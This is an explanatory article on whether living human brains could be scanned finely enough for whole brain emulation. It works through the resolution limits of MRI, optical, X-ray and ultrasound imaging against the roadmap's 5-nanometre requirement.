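# Non-destructive brain scanning and its resolution limits for whole brain emulation

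## What must a brain scan show, and what did the 2008 roadmap conclude?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. A scanner would record the brain's structure in fine detail, image-processing programs would turn the recording into a model of its neurons and their connections, and a computer would run the model, which should then behave much as the original brain would have. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) laid out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that followed a workshop there in May 2007. Their plan starts from a dead, preserved brain that a machine cuts into thin slices. Whether a scanner could instead record a living person's brain without harming it depends on how small the parts a scan must show are, and on how small a part any scanner can resolve inside a living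 head.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would need the memory itself, so the scan has to capture whatever physical form memories take.

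Much of that form is probably wiring. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron sends electrical pulses down a thin fibre called an axon and receives signals on branches called dendrites. The axon of one neuron meets the dendrite of another at a synapse, a junction some 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs joined to the dendrite by a narrow neck. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A map of all of them, showing which neuron connects to which, is called a connectome.

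"Non-destructive" can refer to what happens to the tissue or to the person. Here it means scanning a living brain that survives with its function intact. Sandberg and Bostrom also consider scanning a frozen or chemically fixed brain with MRI (magnetic resonance imaging), which they rightly describe as not destructive to the tissue. Since that brain is not alive, "scanning without sectioning" is a clearer name. Destructive scanning takes a preserved brain apart, usually by shaving off thin layers and imaging them one at a time. A good result with dead tissue is weak evidence that a method would work on living tissue, because a preserved brain keeps still, can stay in the machine as long as needed, and can absorb doses of radiation that would injure a patient.

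### From a 50-nanometre fibre to 10²¹ voxels

The thinnest axons and the necks of spines are about 50 nanometres across, sometimes less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a scan needs a resolution of about 5 nanometres to resolve them, which puts ten image points across a 50-nanometre fibre. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The coarser third dimension suits electron microscopy, which images with electrons instead of light and for which 50 nanometres is a typical slice thickness. A scanner that did not slice the tissue would not need a coarser resolution in one direction, and a cube of the same volume would be about 11 nanometres on a side.

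The scan needs this resolution along the whole fibre, not just at the synapses. Some axons run from the cortex to the lower spine, and if the trace breaks anywhere, the synapses beyond the break belong to an unknown neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a single millimetre of axon, imaged every 20 nanometres, spans 50,000 images, so even rare tracing errors can spoil a reconstruction.

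A 3D image is made up of voxels, small blocks of volume that each have their own value. A voxel of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, or 1.25 × 10⁻²⁴ cubic metres. Dividing the volume of a 1.4-litre brain (1.4 × 10⁻³ cubic metres) by the volume of one voxel gives about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels.

(1.4 × 10⁻³) ÷ (1.25 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels

The roadmap has this figure in one place and 1.4 × 10²¹ in another. The larger number corresponds to a brain of 1.75 litres, well above the usual adult range of 1.0 to 1.4 litres, so the smaller one is the better estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom add that perhaps only a tenth of the volume needs the full resolution, since a coarser image would be enough for the interiors of cell bodies and for large fibre tracts. That would shrink the data tenfold, but the scanner would still need to resolve 5 nanometres in the remaining tenth.

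### Why resolution may not be enough

How much a scan must record depends on how much of a neuron's machinery the model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at the workshop. Level 1 describes the brain as a set of functional modules. Level 4 describes it as a network of neurons that fire pulses, with a changing state for each synapse. Level 5 adds the cell's electrical detail, including its ion channels (protein pores that let charged atoms cross the membrane). Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses), and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. The remaining levels add finer detail, down to single molecules and then quantum effects at level 11.

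In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, though two were more hopeful about coarser models and two thought that parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The 5 × 5 × 50 nanometre requirement is therefore based on the judgement of a dozen or so invited specialists, not on experiment. It also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some size, fine detail affects the brain's larger workings so weakly or so regularly that a simpler description can replace it. If the brain has no such cut-off, they write, emulation is infeasible, and a better scanner would not help.

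Sandberg and Bostrom believed that the microscopes of 2008 already had the resolution needed for a model at level 5 or coarser, and that the remaining work was to scale them up. For a more detailed model, higher resolution would add little. The scan would have to identify proteins, possibly their chemical states, and the presence of metabolites or RNA, the working copies of genes. The workshop's consensus range included level 6, so emulation may well require this chemical information.

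A scan that records only shape may not be enough even for level 5. Shape gives some clues to what a synapse does. In the cortex, synapses with a prominent dense patch on the receiving side make up 75 to 95 per cent of the total and mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin patch appear to inhibit it. But Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether shape also reveals a synapse's strength, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list receptor types and ion channels among the details that electron microscopy barely captures. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that critics faulted Kenneth Hayworth's 2010 proposal to embed, slice and image a preserved brain because such a scan would contain no molecular information.

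Neuroscientists have not settled what a scan must show. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 of them, in which 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength. Yet a majority thought that recovering a memory from a static brain would require reading the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain's structure, plus recordings from other members of the species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. With electrical recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the median rose to 62 per cent, which suggests that many neuroscientists expect a living brain to supply information that a dead one cannot. However, only 7 to 12 per cent of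 those invited replied, and these are opinions about something nobody has tried.

Sandberg and Bostrom worried less about this. A scan of structure alone would lose whatever the brain held as ongoing activity, so they expected the emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. They expected no further loss, because people have kept their identity after comas and after near-drowning in cold water that stopped their brain activity.

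A looser definition of emulation might require less of the scanner. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), defines a minimal brain emulation as a model that covers approximately all neurons, follows an accurate synapse-level connectome, includes a diversity of cell types, represents each neuron as at least a point, and runs on the timescale of neuronal firing. A point neuron has no branches and no map of the ion channels along them, so this minimum is close to the roadmap's level 4. The web edition defines "whole brain" as 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume, while the full report uses 90 per cent of the neurons.

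This definition relaxes the modelling requirements far more than the scanning requirements. A synapse-level connectome still requires tracing 50-nanometre axons, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that the usual standard among researchers who make such maps is 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel. With 20-nanometre cubes, a 1.4-litre brain comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁰ voxels, a sixth of the roadmap's number, and the finest voxel dimension rises from 5 nanometres to 20. These changes matter for electron microscopy, but both are less than tenfold, and telling cell types apart may add to the scanning requirements by calling for molecular labels as well as shape. The definition is also only a minimum, so a model can meet it and still be a poor copy of the brain in question.

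### The case against scanning a living brain

Sandberg and Bostrom dealt with living brains in a short appendix, which sets out four conditions that a scan would have to meet.

The most concrete problem is movement. The scanner must either work faster than the tissue moves or track it accurately. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements from 1982 showing that in cats, the arterial pulse moves the brain by 110 to 266 micrometres for 330 to 400 milliseconds at a time, and breathing moves it by 300 to 950 micrometres. The tissue may be stable for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds. The review *Are Movement Artifacts in Magnetic Resonance Imaging a Real Problem?* gives similar figures for humans: up to 100 micrometres for the pulsation in some brain regions, and up to 1,000 micrometres for the head movements of healthy, cooperative adults. A shift of 100 micrometres is 20,000 times the 5 nanometres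 that the scan has to resolve. The pulsation also deforms the tissue, so clamping the skull would not cancel it. A scanner that worked only in the still moments between beats would have to find the same fibre again each time, to within a few nanometres. The researchers who measured the cats suggested a heart bypass that keeps the blood flowing without a pulse, but this would require major surgery.

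The scanner must also image across the full width of an intact brain, about 150 millimetres, unless instruments go inside it. The scan must not deposit enough energy to hurt the subject, or rely on harmful dyes, tracers or contrast agents. It must leave the subject's mental and neural state largely unchanged, or the emulation would copy a brain that the scanner had disturbed.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue by elimination from these conditions. Light cannot produce a sharp enough image over the required distance, even with techniques that use only the first light to arrive. An X-ray beam intense enough to image the tissue would damage it. That leaves MRI as the only non-invasive method that could meet the conditions even in principle. But they write that the random movement of water molecules makes it impossible for MRI to resolve anything smaller than 7.7 micrometres. Emulation at the level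 of synapses needs much finer detail, so they conclude that this limit "probably rules out MRI".

Zanichelli and colleagues report that automated analysis of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex found 150 million synapses, or roughly 65 in a cube 7.7 micrometres on a side. An image at that resolution would give all 65 a single value and would not show which neurons they joined.

The roadmap's own list of scanning methods gives a slightly different limit for MRI, 5.5 micrometres. The difference hardly matters, because both figures are far coarser than 5 nanometres.

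| Method | Finest detail in the roadmap | Gap to 5 nm, in powers of ten | What it images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | above 5.5 µm | 3.0 | unfrozen tissue |
| MR microscopy (MRI at very fine scale) | 3 µm | 2.8 | small samples |
| All-optical histology | 0.7 µm | 2.1 | tissue that a laser strips away in layers |
| X-ray microtomography | 0.47 µm | 2.0 | small, metal-stained samples |
| X-ray microscopy | 30 nm | 0.8 | specimens up to 10 µm thick |
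| Electron microscopy of slices on tape | 5 nm, in slices of 40 nm | 0 | preserved, sectioned tissue |

A thousandfold gap in length is a gap of about a hundred millionfold in volume, since a cube 5.5 micrometres on a side would hold some 130 million voxels of the size the workshop asked for. The methods that come close to 5 nanometres work on thin specimens or dead tissue, and the one method that can image a whole living head falls furthest short of that resolution.

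Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the prospects for non-destructive scanning "do not look good at present". They thought it would require at least very invasive imaging from inside the brain's blood vessels, or advanced nanomedicine, such as a trillion tiny machines stationed in or on the neurons.

The roadmap's argument by elimination covers only a few scanning methods and omits ultrasound, so it may have missed a workable one. Its 7.7-micrometre limit for MRI comes from a single 2002 paper, and a footnote in the same appendix mentions a finer image, of about 3.5 micrometres, that took 30 hours to record. Even a tenfold error in the limit would not change the conclusion about MRI, which would still be about 150 times too coarse for the roadmap's requirement and nearly 40 times too coarse for 20-nanometre voxels.

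## How finely can MRI image a living brain?

MRI works through an intact skull because magnetic fields and radio waves pass through the head with little loss. The radio waves are centimetres long even inside tissue, so no lens could focus them on a cell. An MRI scanner locates the source of a signal by another method, which sets the limits on its resolution.

### How a scanner makes an image

The MRI signal comes from protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, mostly in water molecules. Each proton acts as a tiny magnet. Slightly more protons line up with the scanner's main magnetic field, measured in tesla (T), than against it, and only this excess produces a signal. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) puts the excess at about one proton in 100,000 at 1 T.

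A pulse of radio waves tips the aligned protons sideways. They then wobble around the direction of the field like tilted spinning tops, at a frequency proportional to the field's strength (42.6 megahertz per tesla). A coil around the head picks up the faint radio signal they give off.

In a uniform field all the protons would wobble at the same frequency, and the signal would carry no information about position. The scanner therefore adds a gradient, a small extra field that grows steadily from one side of the head to the other. Protons on the stronger side wobble faster, so a computer can sort the signal by frequency to find how much came from each position, a method called frequency encoding. For the other directions the scanner uses phase encoding. It briefly switches on a gradient before it records, which puts protons at different positions out of step by different amounts, and it repeats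 the measurement many times with different gradient strengths.

Two nearly equal frequencies take time to tell apart, just as two nearly identical musical notes do. The finest detail that a recording can separate is

Δx = π/(γGT)

where G is the field gradient in tesla per metre, T is the recording time, and γ is a constant for protons, 2.675 × 10⁸ radians per second per tesla. A gradient of 0.1 T/m and a recording of 100 milliseconds give 1.2 micrometres. The strength of the main field does not appear in the formula. If nothing else mattered, a weak gradient and a long recording would resolve a synapse.

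But the signal fades within about 10 to 100 milliseconds as the protons fall out of step. The protons also take roughly 100 to 1,000 milliseconds to line up with the main field again, ready for the next pulse. These two processes are called relaxation. A fading signal spans a range of frequencies, which blurs the image. Marblestone and colleagues calculate a blur of about 14 micrometres for a signal that fades in 5 milliseconds under a gradient of 0.1 T/m. Doubling the gradient halves the blur, so relaxation is a smaller obstacle than weak signal or moving water.

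### The signal runs out first

A voxel half as wide in each dimension has an eighth of the volume, so it contains an eighth as many protons and gives an eighth of the signal, while the noise stays the same. Averaging repeated scans improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by the square root of the number of scans, so recovering the lost factor of eight takes 64 scans. Scan time therefore increases with the inverse sixth power of voxel width.

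*Experimental demonstration of diffusion limitations on resolution and SNR in MR microscopy* (Hardy, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same factor of 64 for a scan that uses only phase encoding. With frequency encoding in one direction, the factor is 32, because one longer recording collects the extra samples in that direction.

The Iseult scanner at the NeuroSpin centre near Paris shows what this means in practice. Its 132-ton magnet produces 11.7 T, a higher field than any earlier scanner had used on people. Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI*, recorded a living volunteer's whole brain in 13 minutes with voxels 0.55 millimetres wide. To reach 5.5 micrometres, the lower of the two limits in the roadmap, the voxels would have to be 100 times narrower. Each would give a millionth of the signal, and averaging would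 take 100⁶ times as long:

13 minutes × 10¹² ≈ 25 million years

If each halving of voxel width multiplies scan time by only 32, the scan would still take about 250,000 years. Even with voxels 22 micrometres wide, each of which would hold one neuron on average in mouse cortex, it would take about 6,000 years.

Stronger magnets help, but not nearly enough. Boulant and colleagues compared scans at 3 T and 11.7 T that took the same time and had similar contrast relative to the noise. With slices of the same thickness, the voxels were 0.5 millimetres wide at 3 T and 0.2 millimetres wide at 11.7 T. The nearly fourfold increase in field therefore reduced voxel volume sixfold, whereas reaching 5.5 micrometres requires a millionfold reduction. *Germany's journey toward 14 Tesla human magnetic resonance* describes plans for a 14 T scanner. If the same trend held, its voxels would be about 8 per cent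 narrower than those at 11.7 T.

A more radical remedy would be to line up all the protons instead of the tiny excess. At 11.7 T this would raise the signal roughly ten thousandfold. But resolution improves only with the cube root of the signal, so a 13-minute scan would reach about 20 to 30 micrometres. That is still too coarse to separate neighbouring neurons, let alone their fibres.

MR microscopy gets much finer images by using a smaller receiver coil. *A practical prescription for magnetic resonance microscopy in a horizontal bore magnet* (Dhakal, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) lists highly sensitive microcoils and powerful gradients among the equipment the technique needs. A coil about a millimetre across picks up far more signal from a tiny piece of tissue inside it than a head-sized coil could, but it cannot do this for tissue deep in an intact brain.

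### Water moves during the measurement

Diffusion, the random wandering of molecules, sets the second limit. In a time T, a water molecule typically ends up at a distance

d = √(6DT)

from where it started, where D is the diffusion coefficient, about 2,300 square micrometres per second for free water. This diffusion length is 37 micrometres for a recording of 100 milliseconds and 12 micrometres for one of 10 milliseconds. Marblestone and colleagues take it as the approximate resolution of the image, because any detail finer than the diffusion length smears out during the recording.

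A shorter recording reduces the smearing, but by the first formula it also needs a stronger gradient. Setting both the diffusion length and Δx equal to the voxel width gives the gradient at which the two requirements just meet:

G = 6πD/(γΔx³)

The requirement grows very fast because of the cube. The table lists it alongside the time averaging would take on Iseult, scaled from the 0.55-millimetre image.

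| Voxel width | Averaging time on Iseult | Time in which water wanders one voxel width | Gradient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 250 days | 0.7 seconds | 0.00016 T/m |
| 10 µm | 680,000 years | 7 milliseconds | 0.16 T/m |
| 5.5 µm | 25 million years | 2 milliseconds | 1 T/m |
| 1 µm | 680 billion years | 0.07 milliseconds | 160 T/m |
| 50 nm | 4 × 10¹⁹ years | 0.2 microseconds | 1.3 million T/m |

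The strongest gradients in use on human heads reach about 0.5 T/m, in the Connectome 2.0 research scanner in Boston, which is enough for a resolution of about 7 micrometres. Down to roughly that size, the limit is the signal, because collecting enough of it for a 10-micrometre image would take 680,000 years. Below about 7 micrometres, diffusion also rules out an image with these gradients, however long the scan. At 1 micrometre the best human gradient is some 300 times too weak, and at 50 nanometres, the width of the thinnest axons, more than two million times too weak.

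Recording for longer with the weaker gradient does not solve this problem. At 0.5 T/m, separating details 1 micrometre apart would take 23 milliseconds, and water diffuses about 18 micrometres in that time. Protons that move through a gradient also fall out of phase with their neighbours, which weakens the signal. By the standard formula for this loss, less than 10⁻¹⁹ of the signal would remain.

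These gradients are order-of-magnitude estimates. Water diffuses perhaps half as fast in tissue as it does when free, and it travels less far along any one direction than the three-dimensional formula gives. Correcting for both could lower the required gradient about sevenfold. Because the required gradient scales with the inverse cube of the distance to be resolved, this would improve the resolution at a given gradient by a factor of only about two.

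### Is 7.7 micrometres a floor?

Sandberg and Bostrom took their 7.7-micrometre limit from a 2002 article by Paul Glover and Peter Mansfield, *Limits to Magnetic Resonance Microscopy*. The limit depends on the strength of the gradient, so it is not a law of nature. In the estimate above, 7.7 micrometres corresponds to a gradient of about 0.36 T/m, and the roadmap's other figure, 5.5 micrometres, corresponds to about 1 T/m.

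The roadmap's own footnote describes a 30-hour image with voxels of 3.7 × 3.3 × 3.3 micrometres, well below 7.7 micrometres. Hardy and colleagues report that the sample was polymer beads, imaged in a 9-tesla magnet with gradients of up to 6 T/m. At 6 T/m, the estimated resolution is 3 micrometres, close to what the experimenters achieved. Other groups have since gone below 7.7 micrometres with biological samples. One imaged mammalian neurons at 4.7 micrometres, using a coil 200 micrometres across, a gradient of 3 T/m and about 22 hours of scanning. The finest resolution that Hardy and colleagues list, 2.7 micrometres, came from a frozen mixture of water and glycerin after 52 hours.

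None of this is close to possible in a living head. The bead experiment used a gradient twelve times as strong as the strongest used in human scanning, and a tiny sample that stayed still for more than a day. The signal calculation is stronger support for the roadmap's conclusion about living brains than the diffusion limit that Sandberg and Bostrom relied on.

The quoted voxel size can also overstate an image's resolution. Hardy and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the signal from a single point spread out in the image. They used a 15.2-tesla animal scanner, gradients of up to 1 T/m and a thin glass tube of copper sulphate solution.

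| Nominal voxel width | Measured, frequency encoding | Measured, phase encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 14.9 µm | 24.8 µm | 22.8 µm |
| 10 µm | 19.6 µm | 15.5 µm |
| 8 µm | 19.5 µm | 16.4 µm |

Reducing the voxel size from 10 to 8 micrometres did not improve the measured resolution. The measurement uses extra gradients that add blur, so the true widths are probably smaller, and the theory predicts 13.7 and 10.7 micrometres for the 8-micrometre voxels. Either way, the real resolution is worse than the nominal one. In a separate test, the signal in small voxels fell faster than their shrinking volume could explain, and a model that included diffusion fitted the data much better than one without it.

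Phase encoding did better because the scanner switches the gradient off before recording, so the water has less time to move while the gradient is on. Hardy and colleagues used this method to image a piece of rat spinal cord at an in-plane resolution of about 10 micrometres in a little over two hours. But the slice was 250 micrometres thick, so each voxel had 25 times the volume of a 10-micrometre cube.

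Dhakal and Gore (2026), in *Diffusion broadening of the point spread function in steady-state MRI*, derive a further blur that arises between recordings. Fast scans send in the next radio pulse before the protons have fully lined up again, so part of each signal comes from protons that lined up several pulses earlier and have been diffusing since. The length of this blur depends on how far each pulse tips the protons. For small angles it approaches √(D·T₁), where T₁ is the time the protons take to line up again. For a 90-degree pulse it falls to √(D·TR/2), where TR is the time between pulses.

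For pulses 50 milliseconds apart and typical tissue values, Dhakal and Gore calculate that a single point blurs to 39 micrometres at a tip angle of 10 degrees and 11 micrometres at 80 degrees. The result comes from theory and simulation, and nobody has yet tested it on tissue. If it is right, stronger gradients alone will not remove the blur. Larger tip angles and faster pulses would reduce it, but they leave the protons little time to recover. Reducing the blur to 1 micrometre would take 90-degree pulses 2 milliseconds apart. With a T₁ of one second, each pulse would then have only about 0.2 per cent of the full magnetisation to act on, which makes the shortage of signal worse. The effect matters below roughly 50 micrometres, a scale that scans of living people have not reached.

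### What living human brains have yielded

Iseult's anatomical images are the best equipment can produce, but they are still far too coarse to show individual cells. Besides the 0.55-millimetre image of the whole brain, Boulant and colleagues obtained slices with details 0.19 millimetres across in about five minutes, though each slice was 1 millimetre thick. They scanned 20 volunteers for 90 minutes each, tested their balance, attention and blood pressure, checked their chromosomes for damage, and found no harm from the field. MRI therefore meets the roadmap's condition that a scan must not injure its subject, at least at this resolution.

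Movement was a bigger problem, spoiling about two-thirds of the high-resolution scans even though the voxels were tens of thousands of times wider than the 5 nanometres the roadmap specifies.

Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time, took longer to get working. The first attempts on Iseult, with two of the original volunteers, failed to show even the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together in a resting brain. The team found that part of the problem was vibrations, which made the magnetic field fluctuate, and changed the shape of the gradient pulses to suppress the vibrations. CEA's *A New Milestone for ISEULT* (August 2026) announced the scanner's first functional images. In *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026) report scanning four men aged 19 to 24, with voxels 1.2 millimetres wide and a complete image of the brain every 2.1 seconds.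 This time the images showed the default mode network, as well as activity in the expected regions when the volunteers read, did sums or pressed buttons.

Obriot and colleagues corrected for movement in two stages. During the scan, a measurement lasting about 2 milliseconds before each recording tracked how the head had shifted, and the scanner adjusted the imaged region to match. Afterwards, software corrected the data for remaining disturbances in the magnetic field. Together, these steps considerably reduced the effects of motion and made the signal more stable. But this kind of correction treats the head as a rigid object, so it cannot undo the way each heartbeat deforms the tissue inside.

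The highest-field scanner has not yet produced the smallest functional voxels. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a custom-built 7-tesla scanner has performed whole-brain functional imaging with 0.56-millimetre voxels. They also credit Iseult with functional images finer than half a millimetre, but the 2024 images they cite were anatomical.

A human brain has 86 billion neurons in 1.4 litres, or about 61,000 per cubic millimetre on average. The sample of human cortex mentioned earlier had about 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre. These densities give a rough idea of what each of these voxels contains.

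| Image of a living human brain | Voxel (mm) | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iseult, anatomical slices | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 | 2,000 | 5 million |
| Iseult, anatomical, whole brain | 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| 7 T, functional, whole brain | 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 | 11,000 | 26 million |
| Iseult, functional, whole brain | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | 100,000 | 260 million |

Neuron density varies widely between brain regions, so the counts could be several times too high or too low for a particular voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the finest functional voxels as containing hundreds to thousands of neurons.

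### Why functional and diffusion MRI do not fill the gap

Functional MRI tracks what neurons do instead of how they connect, but only indirectly, by measuring changes in the blood. Active neurons use oxygen, and the body responds by sending more blood to the area. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, slightly disturbs the magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. When fresh blood changes the amount of this oxygen-poor haemoglobin, the MRI signal changes by a few per cent.

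The blood response that functional MRI measures takes one to two seconds and spreads over roughly a millimetre, whereas a neuron's pulse lasts about 2 milliseconds. Filtering out the signal from larger vessels has revealed somewhat finer patterns, such as the layers of the cortex. Smaller voxels would mostly give a sharper picture of the blood supply, in which many neurons share each small vessel.

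Researchers have tried to detect the neurons' own magnetic fields instead. These fields are around 0.2 billionths of a tesla, and breathing, heartbeat and other bodily processes disturb the signal more than they do. Another approach uses molecules that change the MRI signal when they meet calcium or a neurotransmitter. Marblestone and colleagues note that fast-acting versions would have to reach tissue throughout the brain in substantial concentrations. Even then, weak signal and water diffusion would limit the image's resolution.

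Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through tissue. It uses extra gradient pulses, which weaken the signal more the further the water has moved between them. Membranes hinder this movement, so water inside an axon moves more freely along the fibre than across it. By varying the strength and timing of the pulses, researchers can estimate the width of the spaces that confine the water. *Precision limits of tissue microstructure characterization by Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2019) explains that this can reveal average compartment sizes on the scale of micrometres without an image of any single compartment. The voxels are typically millimetres wide in clinical studies.

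"Micrometre-scale" diffusion MRI does not bring a connectome closer, because it measures averages across each voxel. A voxel's signal can show that its axons are, say, 2 micrometres wide on average and run mostly from front to back. Researchers can join these directions from voxel to voxel to map the brain's large fibre bundles. But the averages would be the same if every axon in the voxel connected to a different neuron than it does now, so they cannot be used to recover the wiring that an emulation needs.

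## Could light, X-rays, ultrasound or implanted sensors do better?

MRI can reach every part of a living brain, but its images are far too coarse to show synapses. Light and X-rays can both resolve structures much smaller than a cell, but brain tissue scatters light within a fraction of a millimetre, and the X-ray dose needed for that resolution kills cells. Ultrasound reaches less deeply into tissue as its resolution increases. Sensors inside the brain would avoid the long path through tissue, but they take up room and give off heat.

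### Light scatters before it gets far

Brain tissue is cloudy like milk because its membranes and fibres deflect photons. After a few deflections, a photon's direction no longer shows where it came from. Marblestone and colleagues put the average distance between deflections at about 25 to 200 micrometres for visible and near-infrared light.

Multiphoton microscopy can image deeper tissue because only the light going in has to stay focused. An infrared laser focuses short pulses on a point inside the tissue. Fluorescent molecules in the tissue glow only if they absorb two or three photons at once, which rarely happens outside the focus because the light there is too weak. The microscope can therefore assign all the fluorescence it collects to that point, even if the light scatters on its way out.

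The best results come from anaesthetised mice with a glass window in the skull. In *Three photon microscopy of mouse brain structure and function at 2 mm* (2026), Rahman, Liu and colleagues imaged blood vessels to a depth of 2.5 millimetres and recorded the activity of single neurons at 2 millimetres. At 2.5 millimetres the background was about as bright as the vessels, so a stronger laser would not have helped. The images resolve capillaries and cell bodies, but not synapses. Two-photon microscopy usually stops at 0.6 to 0.9 millimetres, though *Intensity-based scattering correction enables in vivo two-photon imaging beyond 1 mm* (2026) reports a method that reached 1.2 millimetres.

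A human brain is far too big for this approach, because the laser energy needed at the surface increases exponentially with depth:

E(surface) = E(focus) × e^(z/ℓ)

Here z is the depth and ℓ is the attenuation length, over which the useful part of the beam falls to 37 per cent. *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* gives ℓ as about 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres at a wavelength of 1,300 nanometres and 0.4 millimetres at 1,700 nanometres. With an ℓ of 0.3 millimetres, a focus 2 millimetres down needs about 800 times as much energy as one at the surface. The middle of a human brain is about 75 millimetres from the side. Even at 1,700 nanometres, only about one photon in 10⁸¹ would reach it unscattered. A 100-milliwatt laser running for the age of the universe would emit fewer than 10³⁶ photons.

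The skull is a further obstacle, although imaging through it is possible in mice, whose skulls are a fraction of a millimetre thick. *Recent advances in volumetric super-resolution imaging through computational adaptive optics* describes two-photon imaging of mitochondria (the structures that supply most of a cell's energy) through the intact skulls of living mice. The microscope reshaped the laser beam to cancel the distortion from the bone.

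Ordinary light microscopes also cannot resolve the thinnest axons, because diffraction blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres. STED (stimulated emission depletion) microscopy overcomes this limit by adding a second laser beam with a dark centre. This beam switches off fluorescence everywhere except in that centre, which can be much smaller than the wavelength.

In *Dense 4D nanoscale reconstruction of living brain tissue*, Velicky, Miguel and colleagues (2023) used STED microscopy on living slices of mouse hippocampus. They filled the spaces between cells with dye, so every cell showed up as a dark shape, and reached a resolution of about 130 nanometres at depths of up to 50 micrometres. Repeated scans at full exposure made the cells disintegrate, so the team cut the light by 86 per cent and trained a neural network to restore the image.

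Even this resolution is too coarse for a connectome. A neuroscientist working from the images alone assigned 73 per cent of 129 spines to the correct dendrite. In a test with nine thin axons, a tracer correctly followed 302 of 565 micrometres, and the error-free stretches averaged 34 micrometres. The method is also slow. Recording a volume of 1,737 cubic micrometres took 140 seconds, and at that rate a human brain would take 3.6 million years.

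Super-resolution imaging is rarer in living animals, with only a handful of studies according to *Understanding the nervous system*, in anaesthetised mice with windows in their skulls. *Cognitive synaptopathy* reports that Katrin Willig's group followed dendritic spines in a mouse's cortex for up to a month at a resolution of 100 nanometres. *MINFLUX fluorescence nanoscopy in biological tissue* (Moosmayer, Kiszka and colleagues, 2024) reports single-digit nanometre resolution several tens of micrometres deep in tissue. That is close to the resolution the roadmap specifies, but at less than a thousandth of the depth needed. MINFLUX also locates individual fluorescent molecules, so tracing an axon would require labels densely spaced along its whole length.

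In people, light gives a much coarser picture. In *Photon transport through the entire adult human head*, Radford, Gradauskas and colleagues (2025) measured pulses of near-infrared light that had crossed an adult head. Light scatters too often along the way to form a sharp image, but it still carries information about the blood. *High-density diffuse optical tomography for imaging human brain function* explains how an array of light sources and detectors on the scalp can map changes in blood oxygenation.

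| Living tissue | Method | Depth | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain slices | STED | 0.05 mm | details of about 130 nm |
| Mouse | two-photon | 1.2 mm | neurons in the hippocampus |
| Mouse | three-photon | 2 mm | activity of single neurons |
| Mouse | three-photon | 2.5 mm | capillaries |
| Human | diffuse near-infrared light | more than 1 cm | blood oxygenation |

### X-rays resolve enough but kill the tissue

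X-ray wavelengths are a few nanometres or less, so diffraction is not a problem. The X-ray microscopes in the roadmap resolve 30 nanometres. But an X-ray photon carries enough energy to break chemical bonds, and a sharp image requires a great many photons.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite 1996 measurements of how much exposure living material can take. Above 4 × 10⁵ photons per square micrometre, myofibrils (the threads that make muscle contract) stop working. Above 10⁶, yeast cells can no longer keep out a dye, a sign that they are dead or punctured. Microscopes with 50-nanometre resolution exceed both thresholds. A very short pulse could record an image before the tissue moved, but the tissue would still absorb the dose.

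A rough calculation for a whole head gives the same answer. A voxel half as wide changes the beam half as much, so detecting it takes four times as many photons through a quarter of the area. Halving the voxel's width therefore multiplies the dose by 16. A hospital CT scan of the head, which builds a 3D image from X-rays, delivers about 0.05 grays (joules per kilogram) and shows details of about half a millimetre. By this scaling, a resolution of 50 micrometres would take 500 grays, far more than a person could survive. At 50 nanometres the dose would be 5 × 10¹⁴ grays, enough to vaporise the brain.

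### Ultrasound loses detail or depth

Sound travels through brain tissue at about 1,500 metres per second, so its wavelength is 150 micrometres at 10 megahertz and 15 micrometres at 100 megahertz. The wavelength roughly sets the finest detail in an ordinary ultrasound image. Higher frequencies also fade faster. Marblestone and colleagues give losses of 0.5 decibels per centimetre per megahertz in brain and 22 in bone, where every 10 decibels is a tenfold loss of power.

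At 100 megahertz, brain tissue weakens ultrasound by 50 decibels, or 100,000-fold, per centimetre. Because an echo has to travel both ways, a scanner that could detect echoes 80 decibels weaker than its pulse could image only the outer 8 millimetres of the brain, even with the skull removed. The finest detail it could show would be about the size of a cell body.

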